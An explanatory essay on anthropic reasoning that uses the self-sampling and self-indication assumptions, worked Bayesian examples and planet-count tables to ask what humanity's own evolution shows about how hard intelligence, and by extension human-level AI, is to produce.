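# Self-sampling and self-indication: what our own evolution shows about how easily intelligence evolves

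## Why is our own evolution biased evidence about how hard intelligence is?

Anthropic reasoning is the study of what people can infer from evidence that includes their own existence. One of its standard problems is how easily intelligence evolves. Earth is the only planet known to have life, and evolution there took roughly four billion years to produce beings intelligent enough to ask how they came to exist. Nobody knows whether the same thing happens on most planets with life or on almost none.

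Our own evolution is a single case, and a biased one. People can only study how easily intelligence evolves from a planet where it did evolve, because a planet where it didn't has nobody on it to study anything. Philosophers have two leading rules for handling this kind of evidence, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SSA, the bare fact that we evolved provides little information about how often intelligence evolves, while under SIA it is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

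The disagreement matters outside philosophy because writers on artificial intelligence have long used human evolution to judge how hard such intelligence is to build.

### The evolutionary argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He thought that engineers and natural selection work in much the same way, by trying many possibilities and combining the best, so what one can do is a rough guide to what the other can do. If a device is too difficult for our technology to design, we should not expect to find it in nature, and if we do find something in nature, designing its equal is "not an impossibly difficult task". He compared AI researchers with the builders of the first aeroplanes, who could see from birds, bats and insects that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

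Two years later, in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) argued that intelligence is not just possible but "does not require improbable leaps", because evolution had produced moderate intelligence several times, in octopuses and birds as well as in mammals. He also drew a timetable from the fossil record, with about 300 million years from the first neuron to the worm, about the same from the worm to simple vertebrates, and another 300 million from there to humans. He thought electronics was passing the same milestones every thirty years, which put truly smart machines at 2010.

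In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if evolution could do that, then we can produce AI before long. By "before long" he meant within centuries, provided no disaster or deliberate decision prevents it. The support for the second premise is that evolution had no foresight and no intelligence to start from, so people, who have both, ought to get there much faster.

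Chalmers considered the objection that evolution might have "needed an enormous amount of luck" to produce intelligence. He responded by rewording both premises to refer to evolution producing intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who believes in extraordinary luck must then reject the first premise, which Chalmers still found plausible. But a mechanical process can still involve extraordinary luck, as when a lottery machine picks a winner. The mechanism of natural selection doesn't rule out that Earth was one success among a billion failures.

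Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this gap the subject of a paper. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, divide the evolutionary argument into four steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, then building a machine of human-level intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
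4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Step 1 is well established, and Shulman and Bostrom grant step 4. Step 3 extends the argument from biology to engineering and needs separate support from what human designers can do. Step 2 is a much stronger claim than step 1, because something can happen once even if it is extremely unlikely. People tend to pass over step 2 because it can sound like a restatement of step 1.

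In some versions of the argument, engineers rerun evolution on fast computers instead of designing intelligence themselves. Shulman and Bostrom point out that these versions also depend on step 2. If Earth was a rare success, the engineers would have to simulate a vast number of planets to be reasonably sure of producing one mind, and would need correspondingly more computing power.

Shulman and Bostrom define "hard" by describing two scenarios. In the first, Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the second, Hard Intelligence, workable designs for intelligence are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever evolves one. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) estimates that the observable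 universe probably contains no more than 10²⁴ planets. If Hard Intelligence is true, the universe must extend enormously further than we can see for there to be much chance of intelligence evolving even once, and any intelligent species that does evolve will almost certainly have no neighbours within view.

### The observation selection effect

In a large enough universe, intelligence evolves on a few planets even if Hard Intelligence is true. Each of those planets has a civilisation, meaning a population of evolved beings intelligent enough to ask how they came to exist. Its biologists use fossils and genomes to trace an unbroken line of descent from the first cells to themselves, and correctly conclude that evolution produced them. If Non-hard Intelligence is true instead, there are vastly more civilisations, and the biologists in every one of them make the same discovery.

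Our own evolution is biased evidence about how easily intelligence evolves because of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. However rarely intelligence evolves, every evolved civilisation will find that it evolved on its own planet. Similarly, a reporter who interviews only lottery winners could talk to a thousand of them without learning whether the odds of winning were one in ten or one in ten million.

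The bias can affect what we infer from events far back in our past. *Observer selection effects*, a text from the Future of Humanity Institute, lists some of the accidents that may have led to us: an unusually stable star at the right distance, a moon that steadies the planet, a giant neighbour that deflects comets, the chemical coincidence that produced cells, and a long series of improbable evolutionary steps. Every intelligent species could draw up such a list, so we can't infer from the length of ours how many such species there are. Shulman and Bostrom would add the nervous system, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) and even the laws of physics. If an event had to happen for us to exist, we were certain to find it in our past, so we can't tell from finding it there how likely it was.

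The selection effect removes a reason for thinking that intelligence evolves easily, but it is not evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve. A biologist who has independent grounds for believing that brains like ours evolve readily, such as a theory of how nervous systems grow, can still believe it. But the biologist cannot count the existence of humans as a successful test of that theory.

The history of life on Earth still provides some evidence despite observer selection effects. *Children of time*, a paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, says that estimates of how likely intelligence is must allow for these effects, but it also describes our single biosphere as "far from uninformative". The informative parts of that history are those that could have gone differently and still left people here to observe them.

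### The contrast with echolocation

Bats and dolphins find their way by echolocation, emitting sounds and locating objects by the echoes. Skeptic's *The Asteroid That Made a Mouse Into a Man* notes that this ability evolved separately in bats and in the group that includes whales and dolphins. Humans descend from neither, so our existence did not guarantee that we would find echolocation on Earth. People might easily have evolved on a planet without it, and they could have observed that it was absent.

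Shulman's lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compare two inferences. The first is that sonar exists on Earth, so it is probably not ridiculously hard to evolve. The second draws the same conclusion about intelligence because intelligence also exists on Earth. To a naive engineer, the inferences look the same, and sonar and intelligence seem about equally difficult. Shulman labels the sonar inference "sensible" and the intelligence inference "suspect".

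A little probability theory shows exactly where they part. In the standard vocabulary, which Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, set out before turning to life in the universe, the *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The *likelihood* is the probability that the evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were true. The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. Bayes' rule connects the three, and for two competing hypotheses A and B and evidence E the handiest way to write it is in odds:

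P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. Evidence therefore shifts the odds towards the hypothesis under which it is more probable, by a factor equal to that ratio. If the two likelihoods are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Shulman and Bostrom apply the rule to echolocation. Let A be the hypothesis that echolocation evolves on every planet with a population of observers like ours, and B the hypothesis that it evolves on 1 per cent of such planets. Suppose A and B start out equally probable. Observers on one of these planets then find bats, which echolocate. The likelihood of finding echolocation is 1 under A and 0.01 under B, so the odds of A to B move from 1:1 to 100:1, and the probability of A rises to 100/101, or about 99 per cent. Someone who initially thought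 B a thousand times more probable than A would still favour B, but only by ten to one.

If we replace echolocation with intelligence, the evidence is that a civilisation looking into its origins finds that evolution produced it. The likelihood of this is 1 whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the observation doesn't change the odds.

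The echolocation inference concerns only planets that already have observers, so it shows only how easily sonar evolves once the conditions for observers are in place. Mammals, nervous systems, or suitable atmospheres could be rare in the universe as a whole without affecting the result.

A more serious worry is that the calculation for intelligence depends on how one describes the evidence. Suppose one describes it as "Earth produced a civilisation". Earth is a particular planet, and it might not have produced one. The probability that a given planet with life produces a civilisation is more than a half under Non-hard Intelligence and 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ under Hard Intelligence. The evidence then overwhelmingly favours Non-hard Intelligence, which restores the second step of the evolutionary argument. One can reply that nobody singled out Earth in advance. We study Earth because we live on it, and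 if some other planet had produced a civilisation instead, its inhabitants would have been studying that planet.

Both descriptions are true, and we cannot use Bayes' rule to choose between them, because it requires likelihoods as inputs. Brewer and colleagues say their method is meant to derive the correct likelihood for problems of this type. SSA and SIA are two older proposals for doing this.

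### The two rules

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the actual observers in some set, called your *reference class*. The assumption doesn't specify this set, which might be all intelligent beings, all human beings, or only observers with memories like yours.

Under SSA, observers give equal probability to being each member of the class because they don't know which member they are. This doesn't require that any actual random process assigned them their places. Brewer and colleagues compare the rule with the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant faces three closed doors with a prize behind one of them. The contestant doesn't know where the prize is, and so is right to give each door a probability of one third, even without believing that the prize was placed at random.

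The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the principle that you should favour a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers in your exact situation that it implies. People often state it more loosely as a preference for hypotheses with many observers, which can mislead. A theory that adds a billion people who can see two suns in their sky gains nothing from them under SIA, because you can see only one sun, so you know you are not one of them.

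Both rules fit into short formulas. Let a *world* be a complete description of how things might be. For each world w, let n(w) be the number of observers in it who have exactly your evidence, and let r(w) be the number of observers in it who belong to your reference class. Then:

SSA: weight of w = prior(w) × n(w) / r(w)

SIA: weight of w = prior(w) × n(w)

A world's probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all the worlds under consideration. A hypothesis such as Hard Intelligence covers many worlds, and its weight is the sum of theirs. If nobody in a world has your evidence, that world gets a weight of zero under either rule.

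The fraction n(w) / r(w) in the first formula is an ordinary likelihood, the chance that a random member of the reference class would have your evidence. The n(w) in the second formula is a head count, which can be far larger than 1, so it cannot itself be a probability. We can see where it comes from by borrowing an example from Brewer and colleagues about an imaginary reasoner named Alice. Each person who fits Alice's general description has some tiny chance, ε, of matching her in every detail, down to the name of a childhood pet. If there are n such people, the chance that Alice exists at all is about n × ε, as long as that product is small. Since ε is the same in every world, it cancels when we compare worlds, leaving only n.

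Shulman sums up the difference by saying that SSA is about proportions and SIA about absolute numbers. If one world contains ten people and another ten billion, and everyone in both shares your evidence, that evidence supports both worlds equally under SSA, but under SIA it supports the larger world a billion times more strongly.

Only the SSA formula contains r(w), the size of the reference class. Shulman and Bostrom, who treat SIA as an addition to SSA, explain why r(w) cancels when you apply both. SIA favors a world with a larger reference class, because it contains more observers you might have been. SSA then penalizes that world by the same factor, because the n(w) people with your evidence make up a smaller share of the class. The product prior(w) × r(w) × n(w) / r(w) therefore simplifies to prior(w) × n(w), so you need to decide who belongs to the reference class only if you use SSA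 without SIA.

### God's Coin Toss

The standard illustration is a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2000) discusses the version that Shulman and Bostrom later used. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates one person in each of ten rooms, numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he does the same with a thousand rooms, numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into another room or communicate with its occupant. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this. How probable is it that the coin landed heads, before and after you learn that your room is one of the first ten?

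Take everyone whom God creates as the reference class. The formulas then give these odds of heads to tails:

| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you know your room number | ½ × 10/10 : ½ × 1,000/1,000 = 1 : 1 | ½ × 10 : ½ × 1,000 = 1 : 100 |
| After you learn that it is 10 or lower | ½ × 10/10 : ½ × 10/1,000 = 100 : 1 | ½ × 10 : ½ × 10 = 1 : 1 |

Under SSA, you start at even odds, because everyone in the reference class wakes up in a room without knowing its number, whether the coin landed heads or tails. You then learn that your room is one of the first ten. If the coin landed heads, all ten people are in those rooms, but if it landed tails, only ten of the thousand are, so a random occupant would have had a 1 per cent chance of being among them. The odds therefore shift to 100:1 in favour of heads, a probability of 100/101.

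Under SIA you start with odds of 100 to 1 for tails, because tails puts a hundred times as many people in your situation. When you learn that your room is among the first ten, you can rule out being any of the other 990 people under tails. That leaves ten people with your evidence under heads and ten under tails, so your odds are now even.

Under both rules, learning your room number moves the odds by a factor of 100 towards heads. The rules differ only in the odds they assign before you learn it, when all you know is that you exist and are in some room.

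The SSA result also depends on the reference class. Shulman and Bostrom mention that it changes if the class includes only people who have discovered that they are in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone in that class has your evidence whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the fraction is 10/10 in both cases and learning the number leaves you at even odds. The SIA column would be the same with this class or any other that includes everyone with your evidence.

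Olum, who defends SIA, argues that you should favor tails before you see your room number, even though you know the coin is fair. If everyone who wakes up believes that the coin landed tails, a thousand possible people are right, and if everyone believes heads, only ten are. He also considers a variant in which God skips the coin and creates both sets of rooms, the ten and the thousand. Both sides agree that, before you see your number, you are a hundred times more likely to be in the large set, and that once you learn it is 10 or lower, you are equally likely to be in either. SIA gives the same odds for the coin toss. Olum holds that people who might have existed should count in the same way as people who do, so the coin makes no difference.

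Olum uses two experiments to show where the disagreement lies. In both, an experimenter tosses a fair coin, then puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. In the first experiment, she picks them at random from a very large pool of volunteers that includes you. You are a hundred times more likely to end up in a room on tails than on heads, so if you find yourself in one, you should reason as SIA prescribes. In the second, she decides in advance to include you and fills the remaining places with other people. Finding yourself in a room then gives you no evidence about the coin, so you should reason as SSA prescribes.

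People agree on the right answer to each experiment but disagree about which one our existence resembles. Olum thinks it resembles the random selection, since you would have a guaranteed place only if God was bound to create you however the coin fell. The opposing view is that you could never have observed your own absence, so your presence should not surprise you. The same disagreement arises in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which one person wakes either once or twice and the number of awakenings corresponds to the number of rooms.

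### A million planets

We can replace the rooms with planets. The hypothesis that intelligence rarely evolves is like heads, because it implies few observers, and the hypothesis that it often evolves is like tails. An important difference is that evolution might produce no observers at all, which can't happen with God's coin.

Suppose a million planets have life. Evolution proceeds independently on each, with the same chance of producing a civilisation. The table compares three hypotheses about that chance. Its last column gives the expected number of civilisations across all the planets, which is the chance multiplied by a million.

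| Hypothesis | Chance that a living planet produces a civilisation | Expected number of civilisations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
| Hard | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Very Hard | 1 in a billion | 0.001 |

An expected number of 0.001 means that one would have to search about a thousand such collections of planets, or a billion planets in all, to find one civilisation. Easy predicts ten thousand times as many civilisations as Hard, but on either hypothesis some are practically certain to arise. On Very Hard, the million planets will most likely never produce one.

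The three hypotheses start with equal priors of one third each, so any difference in their final probabilities must come from the evidence. All civilisations have the same number of members, so counting civilisations is equivalent to counting observers. No civilisation can detect another, just as nobody in God's Coin Toss can see into the next room.

*Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) studies a closely related case, with M sites and an unknown chance that life develops at each. The chance can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas the million-planet example allows only three, and for simplicity every site with life counts as a site with observers. A continuous range is more realistic, because biologists have no grounds for narrowing the chance to three values. But three values are simple enough to work with by hand, and they separate the question of how many civilisations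 there are from the question of whether there are any, which a continuous range would blend.

The inhabitants of one of these planets know the whole set-up except which hypothesis is true. Then they study their fossils and learn that evolution produced them.

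## What does the fact that we evolved show under the self-sampling assumption?

To apply SSA, the inhabitants must first choose a reference class. Suppose they choose everyone in a civilisation on any of the million planets. Every member of that class finds that evolution produced their ancestors, so n(w) and r(w) in the SSA formula are equal. The fraction n(w) / r(w) is therefore 1 whether the world has 100,000 civilisations or only one.

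The only worlds that lose weight are those with no civilisation at all, because nobody in them has the inhabitants' evidence. The weight of a hypothesis is therefore its prior multiplied by the chance that at least one planet produces a civilisation. Call the chance for a single planet p. The planet fails with probability 1 − p, all N planets fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and so:

P(at least one civilisation) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

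With N equal to a million and priors of one third each, the results are:

| Hypothesis | p | Chance of at least one civilisation | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 in 10 | practically 1 | 49.98% |
| Hard | 1 in 100,000 | 0.99995 | 49.97% |
| Very Hard | 1 in a billion | 0.0009995 | 0.05% |

The fact that we evolved supports Easy and Hard almost equally, because the extra civilisations under Easy increase n(w) and r(w) by the same factor. It supports Hard very slightly less because, under Hard, there was a chance of about 1 in 22,000 that no civilisation would evolve on any of the planets. Under Very Hard that chance was 999 in 1,000, so our evolution favours each of the other two hypotheses over Very Hard by about 1,000 to 1.

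The inhabitants also know details such as the shapes of their continents, but these don't affect the comparison, just as the name of Alice's pet doesn't. The date when intelligence appeared would affect it, because that detail is connected with how hard intelligence is to evolve.

Shulman and Bostrom say that SSA favours neither Hard nor Non-hard Intelligence, provided the reference class is something like "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings". Shulman builds this condition into a variant he calls "SSA-civs", which tells you to treat your planet as a random draw from the planets with civilisations. According to *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, a chapter that defends SSA as part of ordinary scientific method, drawing civilisations is equivalent to drawing observers when all civilisations are equally large. When the evidence is only that we evolved, the civilisations don't need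 to be equally large, because everyone in every civilisation shares that evidence.

### Carter's mousetrap

The physicist Brandon Carter, whom Shulman and Bostrom credit with pioneering this approach, had already reached the same conclusion about life in general. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, imagines a barn that is losing wheat to either mice or rats. You set a trap and catch a mouse. This isn't evidence against rats, because you set an ordinary mousetrap, which no rat would fit into, so you would have caught a mouse either way.

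Life on Earth, Carter argues, is like the mouse. We were bound to find it here, so finding it has "no discriminating power at all" between common and rare life. Finding it on a second planet, chosen at random, would be good evidence that life is common. (Carter did go on to argue that life like ours is rare, but from the time it took to evolve.)

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, side with Daniel Whitmire, who objects that Carter evaluates his likelihoods too late. Suppose a coin has landed heads twenty times in a row. This is evidence that the coin is two-headed, because before the tosses a fair coin had only a (1/2)²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of producing that run. It would be absurd to dismiss this evidence on the grounds that the run, having happened, now has probability 1 whatever the coin is like. In the same way,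 Whitmire argues, Earth was once a lifeless planet, so we should ask how probable life was then.

Whitmire is right that old evidence can still be evidence. But the example assumes that somebody picked out the coin before tossing it. Earth came to our attention in a different way, as if a friend had tossed a million coins twenty times each and would show us one only if it came up heads every time. The chance that the friend has a coin to show is about 61 per cent if all the coins are fair, and 100 per cent if they are all two-headed. The run of heads therefore favours two-headed coins by less than two to one, compared with a million to one when the coin is picked in advance.

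Baak and Snoek's calculation fits the second version better than the first. The likelihood they use is the chance that at least one civilisation arises among all the planets, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With the million planets, this favours neither Easy nor Hard, in line with Carter's view. If they had treated Earth as a planet chosen in advance, the likelihood would be p, which would favour Easy over Hard by 10,000 to 1.

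### The floor near p = 1/N

In his mousetrap example, Carter remarks in passing that you learn nothing from catching a mouse "unless mice were very rare indeed", in which case you would probably have caught nothing. Very Hard is the same exception applied to planets, since if it were true, probably no planet would have produced intelligent life. *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science* states the general rule that the existence of intelligent life here counts against only those theories that make even a single inhabited planet unlikely in the whole world.

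When p = 1/N, the expected number of civilisations is one, and the chance of getting at least one is 63 per cent. If p is ten times larger, the chance is 99.995 per cent, and raising p further makes almost no difference. If p is ten times smaller, the chance falls to 9.5 per cent, and below that it shrinks in proportion to p. Brewer and colleagues plot the same curve, also for a million sites, using a related rule. Our existence is therefore evidence against values of p well below 1/N, but it doesn't help us distinguish between values well above 1/N.

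With real planets the floor is extremely low. Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species in the Universe*, estimate that the observable universe has about 4 × 10²¹ planets in the habitable zones of their stars. If each is one trial, the floor is about 2.5 × 10⁻²². At that floor the expected number of civilisations is one, and Baak and Snoek calculate that if at least one exists, the chance of another is 42 per cent.

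Baak and Snoek turn the floor into a statistical limit, calculating with 95 per cent confidence that the expected number of communicating civilisations in the observable universe is more than 0.051. They then apply this limit to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of such civilisations by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of planets with life. When they use a wide range of guesses for each factor, 26 per cent of the resulting cases have fewer than one expected civilisation in the observable universe. Once they discard the cases below the limit, the figure drops to 2.4 per cent.

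That drop depends on counting only the planets within the observable universe. SSA gives no reason to stop there, since a civilisation too distant for us to see still belongs to the reference class. *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe* (2019) considers a universe that went through inflation, a brief period of enormously fast expansion, and estimates that the observable part is probably less than 1/10⁷⁸ of the whole by volume. If planets are equally common elsewhere, at least 4 × 10⁹⁹ of them are in habitable zones, and the floor falls to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or lower. In an infinite universe the floor disappears, because the likelihood that intelligent life exists somewhere is then 1 for any chance above zero (Lacki 2016, *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*).

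Uncertainty about the size of the universe also weakens the floor. Suppose the inhabitants of the million-planet example think it equally probable that there are a million planets with life or a million million. Even if Very Hard is true, the expected number of civilisations in the larger universe is about a thousand. The overall likelihood of Very Hard therefore rises from 0.001 to about 0.5, and the evidence now favours Easy by only 2 to 1. But anyone who still believes Very Hard should consider the larger universe about a thousand times more probable than the smaller one. Baak and Snoek likewise say that they are limiting the expected number of civilisations, pN, rather than p alone.

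A reasoner can also count the same evidence twice. Brewer and colleagues point out that SSA takes the reasoner's existence for granted, so the priors should already reflect it. The table above starts from priors that ignore whether anyone exists, and the 1,000-to-1 penalty corrects for that. Someone who gave Very Hard a probability of one third after taking into account that at least one civilisation exists should not penalise it again.

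### A logarithmic prior

Three hypotheses are too few to represent real ignorance about p. Lacki explains that when a quantity could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude, it seems reasonable to spread the prior evenly over its logarithm, because this gives every scale equal weight. If we assume that p lies between 10⁻¹² and 1, each of the twelve factors of ten in that range gets a probability of 1/12. Three of them lie above 0.001, so the prior probability that p exceeds 0.001 is 3/12, or 0.25.

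With a million planets, the floor is at 10⁻⁶. The five highest bands keep almost all their weight. The band just above the floor, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, keeps 90 per cent, the band just below the floor keeps 30 per cent, the next one down keeps 4 per cent, and the rest keep almost nothing. The remaining weight equals that of about 6.25 full bands. Three full bands lie above 0.001, so the posterior probability that p exceeds 0.001 is 3/6.25, or 0.48.

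An integral gives the same answer. Under this prior the density of p is proportional to 1/p, so the total weight is the integral of [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] / p from 10⁻¹² to 1. For a million planets, this is very nearly ln N + 0.577 = 14.39. The part above p = 0.001 is ln 1,000 = 6.91, which is 6.91/14.39 = 0.48 of the total.

Repeating the calculation for other numbers of planets gives:

| Planets with life (N) | Posterior probability that p exceeds 0.001 |
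|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 |
| 1 million | 0.48 |
| 1 billion | 0.32 |
| 10¹² | 0.25 |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.25 |

If only one planet had life, the evolution of observers there would be strong evidence that observers evolve easily, because no other planet could have produced them. Each additional planet with life is another chance for observers to evolve, so the fact that some exist becomes less informative. When N, the number of planets with life, reaches 10¹², the floor is at the bottom of the assumed range, and the evidence barely changes the prior.

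The bottom of the range, 10⁻¹², is arbitrary, and the further down the range extends, the less probability remains for the higher values. If we extend it to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the prior probability that p exceeds 0.001 falls from 0.25 to 0.03. Lacki makes a similar complaint about an argument by the physicist Max Tegmark, who used a logarithmic prior to conclude that we are probably alone in the observable universe.

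With a million planets the posterior is still 0.48, because the floor removes nearly everything we added. It falls to 0.14 with the 4 × 10²¹ planets of the observable universe, and is back to 0.03 with 4 × 10⁹⁹ planets. A logarithmic prior therefore gives a stable answer only when the universe is small enough for the floor to cut off the prior's lower end. In a very large universe, the answer depends mainly on how small the forecaster initially thought p could be.

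Lacki proposes a different prior, based on uncertainty about how many separate conditions intelligence requires. If each condition holds half the time, ten conditions make p about 1 in 1,000 and a hundred make it about 10⁻³⁰. Spreading belief across orders of magnitude for the number of conditions keeps high values of p reasonably probable while allowing extremely low ones. On this prior he calculates an 18 per cent chance that aliens exist in the observable universe, but this ranges from 1.4 to 47 per cent under other assumptions.

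### Widening the reference class

So far, the reference class has included only members of civilisations. *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science* warns that the choice of class is crucial when the hypotheses imply different numbers of observers, as Easy and Hard do. It can matter whether the class includes other beings, such as nonhuman animals, even if the reasoner knows she is not one of them.

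Suppose the reference class includes every conscious animal. The following calculation is not from the works cited, but it needs only the SSA formula. Assume that each of the million planets has 10¹⁸ conscious animals over its history, whether or not it produces a civilisation, and that each civilisation has 10¹¹ members.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilisations | 100,000 | 10 |
| Civilised beings | 10¹⁶ | 10¹² |
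| Conscious animals | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Civilised share of the class | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² |

Being civilised is now improbable under both Easy and Hard, but it is 10,000 times less probable under Hard. If Easy, Hard and Very Hard start out equally probable, Easy ends up about 10,000 times as probable as Hard and 100 million times as probable as Very Hard.

The exact numbers hardly matter, provided that animals far outnumber civilised beings. Doubling the number of animals per planet halves both shares and leaves their ratio unchanged. Even if a civilisation had as many members as its planet had other conscious animals, the odds would favour Easy by about 9,100 to 1. To bring the odds down to 100 to 1, a civilisation would need a thousand times as many members as its planet had other conscious animals. If civilised beings made up nearly the whole class under both hypotheses, the odds would be close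 to even.

The result is so different because every planet with life contributes the same number of animals to the class. Drawing a conscious animal at random is therefore almost the same as drawing a planet with life at random, and the chance that such a planet has a civilisation is p. The wide class thus brings back, under SSA, a view that Shulman's slides call naive, that Earth is typical of planets in general and not just of those with civilisations. A large universe also no longer protects low values of p from the evidence that we evolved. Adding planets increases the numbers of civilised beings and animals in the same proportion, so under the logarithmic prior the probability that p exceeds 0.001 rises from 0.25 to 0.999 for any finite N.

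Standish (2008), in *Ants are not Conscious*, also takes the wide class of all conscious observers, but concludes that most animals are probably not conscious and so are not in it. Small animals vastly outnumber large ones. Standish estimates that if every animal down to the size of a nematode worm were conscious, a random conscious animal would have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of weighing more than 10 kilograms, as we do.

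His inference undermines the 10,000-to-1 result. Suppose the inhabitants are unsure whether other animals are conscious, and give equal probability to all of them being conscious and to none being conscious. If none are, being civilised has probability 1 under both Easy and Hard. If all are, it has probability 10⁻⁸ under Easy and 10⁻¹² under Hard. When the inhabitants discover that they are civilised, they therefore become almost certain that animals are not conscious, which puts them back in the narrow class, where Easy and Hard are nearly even. Even if they had started out thinking it 100 million times more likely that animals are conscious than that they are not, Easy would be favoured by only 2 to 1. To get close to 10,000 to 1, they would have to include animals in the class whether or not they are conscious, or be practically certain that they are. Many people will find it odd that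 they could learn so much about the minds of animals from being human, and that is a reason to distrust the wide class.

SSA's neutrality between Easy and Hard therefore depends on a narrow reference class, but the class can also be too narrow. In *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, Carter proposes that we reason as if we could have been any observer "sufficiently comparable with ourselves", including extraterrestrials of similar intellect. He warns that a class restricted to our own species would be scientifically sterile, because we could learn nothing from it about the rest of the universe. Yet Shulman and Bostrom include "humans", the class Carter warns against, among those for which SSA favors neither hypothesis.

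Both statements hold if we take the existence of humans for granted, but they can fail if we treat it as part of the evidence, as the SSA formula does when it gives zero weight to worlds without us. Suppose one civilisation in a billion would turn out to be human. The chance that humans exist on any of the million planets is then about 1 in 10,000 under Easy and 1 in 100 million under Hard, so the evidence again favours Easy by 10,000 to 1. Brewer and colleagues similarly warn that a reference class too small for the question produces incorrect results. But with enough planets, humans would almost certainly appear somewhere on either hypothesis, and the odds would return to even.

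## What does the same fact show under the self-indication assumption?

Because SIA doesn't divide by the size of a reference class, the extra civilisations under Easy count in full. The weight of a hypothesis is its prior multiplied by the expected number of civilisations, which is pN. With priors of one third each, the results are:

| Hypothesis | p | Expected number of civilisations | Posterior |
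|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 99.99% |
| Hard | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Very Hard | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 0.000001% |

Under SIA, the fact that we evolved favours Easy over Hard by 10,000 to 1, whereas under SSA it leaves them almost exactly even. It also favours Hard over Very Hard by 10,000 to 1, compared with about 1,000 to 1 under SSA. Under SIA, the weight rises in proportion to p up to p = 1, whereas under SSA it barely changes once p is well above 1/N.

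A strong enough prior can still outweigh this evidence. Inhabitants who began by thinking Hard a million times more probable than Easy would still think it a hundred times more probable.

### A planet picked at random

Suppose an astronomer who lives outside the set-up picks one of the million planets at random and finds a civilisation on it. No selection effect distorts this evidence, because the astronomer would have been there to see the planet even if it had no civilisation. The likelihood of the finding is p, which is 1 in 10 under Easy and 1 in 100,000 under Hard, so the finding favours Easy by 10,000 to 1.

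Under SIA, the inhabitants get the same ratio as the astronomer. The astronomer weights each hypothesis by prior × p, and the inhabitants weight it by prior × pN. N is a million under every hypothesis, so it cancels from the ratio. SIA therefore cancels the observation selection effect exactly, in the sense that people who could only have found themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved get the same odds as someone who examined a planet where it might not have.

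Under SIA, then, the naive engineer who treated intelligence like sonar was right. So was Whitmire, who wanted to ask how probable life was when Earth was still lifeless. His coin example helps explain why. Suppose a friend again tosses a million coins twenty times each, but every run of twenty heads now creates a person, who wakes up beside the coin. A million two-headed coins create a million people, while a million fair coins create about one on average. Under SIA, someone who wakes up beside a coin should therefore favour two-headed coins by about a million to one, exactly as if they had picked that coin before anyone tossed it.

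Brewer and colleagues describe SIA as consistent with ordinary likelihood reasoning in which the data is the reasoner's own existence. On this view, SIA requires only the premise that the reasoner might not have existed, and no special principle about observers.

### What has to stay fixed

SIA no longer gives the same result as observing a random living planet if N depends on p. Suppose that whatever makes intelligence hard to evolve also makes life common, so that there are ten billion living planets under Hard and a million under Easy. Both hypotheses then predict 100,000 civilisations, so under SIA the inhabitants should consider them equally probable. The astronomer, who looks at one living planet, would still favour Easy by 10,000 to 1.

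Uncertainty about N does not change the odds on Easy if N is independent of p. Inhabitants who don't know whether there are a million living planets or a million million will favour Easy by 10,000 to 1 in either case. They will also become almost certain that the larger number is correct, because it implies a million times as many civilisations.

*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies the same reasoning to whether life spreads between planetary systems. According to the paper, a universe where this happens would have a billion times more civilisations than one where it doesn't, so we probably live in such a universe even if life rarely starts from scratch. This limits what SIA can show about the origin of life, because observers could be abundant either because life starts easily or because it spreads widely. Dispersal matters less for the evolution of intelligence on planets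 that already have life. It adds to the number of those planets, but if it doesn't affect how readily each one produces intelligence, the odds between Easy and Hard stay the same.

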